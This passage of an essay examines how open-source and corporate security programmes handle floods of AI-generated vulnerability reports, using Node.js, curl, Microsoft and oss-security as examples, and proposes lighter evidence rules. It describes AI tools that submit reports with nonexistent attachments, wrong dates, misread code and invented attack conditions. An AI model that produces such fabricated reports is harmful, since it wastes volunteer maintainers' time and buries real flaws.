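Reputation thresholds can delay a newcomer's report or discourage the person from reporting at all. Marco Ippolito, who triages reports for Node.js as a volunteer, wrote in HeroDevs' *The AI Security Slop Problem* (2026) that the project's threshold had helped, but not enough. Ippolito worried that a skilled researcher with a new account would give up and leave the vulnerability open. The risk is plausible, but Ippolito doesn't name anyone who gave up.

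Programmes that demand a full exploit also make reporters write a working attack and send it to others before a fix exists. Attackers can use such material quickly. In a 2026 dispute, a researcher calling themselves Chaotic Eclipse published details of unfixed Microsoft vulnerabilities, and attackers started using some of them almost immediately, according to CPO Magazine. The researcher published the details deliberately, so the case is not evidence that exploits leak from bounty programmes.

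Chaotic Eclipse said Microsoft had blocked and then deleted the account they used for reporting flaws. heise online's *Too many zero-days* quotes Dormann as saying he wouldn't be surprised if Microsoft had closed the researcher's case for lack of an exploit video. This was a guess, but if he was right, a demand for proof that was supposed to help Microsoft handle the flaws contributed to their publication.

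### Genuine reports that nobody checks

In July 2026, someone posted four suspicious vulnerability reports to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Two mentioned attachments that weren't there, and the sender insisted on the wrong date for one of them. The moderator, Solar Designer (2026), concluded in *Wasm OCI Image Fetcher Bearer Realm SSRF Bypass* that an AI with little or no human supervision was probably writing the messages. But the moderator was surprised to find that one report, about the networking software Istio, cited a version of the source code that existed.

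Solar Designer accepted that there might be "some substance" to the claims but doubted that anyone would want to spend time on them, and told the sender to stop posting. It is reasonable to ignore someone whose reports contain so many contradictions, but any real flaw in them may then stay unfixed until someone else finds it.

The account behind the false SQLite advisories also published one about a real bug, which The Next Web called "wrapped in bogus metadata". If a maintainer had checked the first ten of the account's 55 advisories, found them all false and dismissed the rest, they would most likely have missed the real bug.

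Automated triage can repeat this mistake on a larger scale. In March 2026 the Node.js team was considering using fixed rules to move obvious noise down the queue, then a language model to pick out the reports that deserved human attention. Ippolito called this "a defeat" and warned that the model might lack the context to recognise a real report and give it a low priority. If nobody later reads the low-priority reports, the team won't learn how often that happens.

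Maintainers seem to spend less time on AI-discovered bugs. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers took about 0.93 fewer actions, such as testing the bug or asking for information, on each report of such a bug than on comparable reports without AI. Some of the AI-discovered bugs left without a verdict may be genuine, but many were recent, and maintainers may still have been working on them.

Nobody appears to have measured how many genuine vulnerability reports programmes reject, or never receive, because the reporter has no proof. The closest figures also come from Liu and colleagues and cover bugs of all kinds. Among reports with a verdict, roughly half described a valid bug, and the share was 45% for those with missing or inadequate reproduction steps. About 37% of all reports lacked adequate steps. If the same was true of reports with a verdict, about a third of the valid bugs were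 reported without adequate steps.

A strict rule would probably lose far fewer than a third. Many of these reporters could have added the steps if the project had asked, and most were describing problems they ran into while using the software, not vulnerabilities they had looked for. The steps may also be only a written list, which is less than a reproducer. Still, the figure shows that reports of genuine bugs often come with incomplete evidence.

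Reports that people never send are even harder to count because they leave no record. Surveyed researchers could say whether a rule had put them off, but someone would have to investigate each unsent finding to learn whether it was correct. If another person later reports the same flaw, the project has no reason to know that someone had already found it.

### What maintainers say in return

Maintainers can reply that triage is also unpaid work, and that without a proof requirement they lose time to other people's carelessness. Ippolito estimates that generating a report takes thirty seconds and reviewing it takes an hour. At Node.js, volunteers do that reviewing on evenings and weekends, and false reports leave them less time for fixes. At curl, one difficult report could take up a volunteer's whole week.

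Checking reports takes a lot of staff time even at large companies. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) cites figures from a talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's programme. Microsoft receives around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. At an hour each, these still take 2,400 hours a month, the equivalent of about 15 full-time engineers.

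Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, thinks limits on who may report are at best a temporary fix. Ellis argues that wrongly rejecting a real report is worse than losing an hour to a false one, because the project may miss the bug and lose the researcher, and the next person to find the flaw might not report it. Ellis would prefer to improve researchers' training and tools.

Ellis's comparison is persuasive for a company that can hire more triagers, but less so for a volunteer team that has run out of hours, because real reports then go unread too. Reproducers also take less time to write now, which strengthens the maintainers' case. Asking for a few minutes of a reporter's time is easier to justify than asking for the days of work that some reproducers once took, as long as the project makes exceptions for flaws that remain hard to reproduce.

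### Softer rules

A project can demand evidence that it can check quickly without insisting on a reproducer.

| What the reporter sends | How a maintainer checks it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A patch | Reads the change and runs the project's tests | It may hide the symptom or introduce another fault |
| A failing test | Runs it before and after the fix | The maintainer needs a build that includes the code |
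| A precise code path | Reads the named lines in order | The reporter may have missed a check elsewhere |
| Realistic conditions for an attack | Considers whether they could arise in practice | The code may not behave as described |

A failing test suits bugs that don't cause a crash. ZeroPath noticed, for example, that curl expected mail servers to use capital letters when announcing support for encryption, although the standard says case doesn't matter. If a server used lower case, curl could carry on without encryption. A test with a lower-case announcement would demonstrate the fault, and the project could keep it in case the bug returned.

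Patches take more judgement. Rogers often used the scanner's suggested fix to understand a finding, but he changed every patch before sending it. He found that many suggestions dealt with the symptom but missed the underlying mistake.

A precise code path is probably the most useful alternative for flaws on rare systems. It also helps maintainers catch crude fabrications, since they can search for a made-up function in seconds. Liu and colleagues provide some support for asking where a fault is. They found that leaving out the affected component was associated with about 33% lower odds that a report was valid, compared with 17% for leaving out the reproduction steps. This suggests that naming the fault's location is at least as good a sign of a valid report as including the steps.

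A code path is weak proof because a report can cite real lines and still misinterpret them. ZeroPath misinterpreted C macros, which are shorthand that the compiler expands into other code, and reported problems that didn't exist. Stenberg noticed that an outdated comment could also cause errors. To refute such a claim, a maintainer has to understand the surrounding code, which may take longer than running a script.

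Other false reports describe the code correctly but assume that an attacker already has too much power. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* suggests asking for either a proof of concept for the whole attack under realistic circumstances or real examples of how the necessary conditions could arise. Ippolito's employer, HeroDevs, kept receiving reports that an attacker could edit a configuration file used by Hibernate, a Java database library. The file is on the server, so anyone able to change it would already have broken in. Asking how the attacker gets access to the file could settle the matter without anyone running code.

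Projects can also ask for evidence in stages. The reporter first names the code and explains the fault in a few sentences, and the maintainer asks for a reproducer only if the claim seems plausible after a quick reading but is still in doubt. Rogers's Kerberos report could have passed the first stage. But a maintainer has to read every plausible claim, so a team as busy as curl's was in 2026 might be able to offer this only to people who had already sent it something useful.
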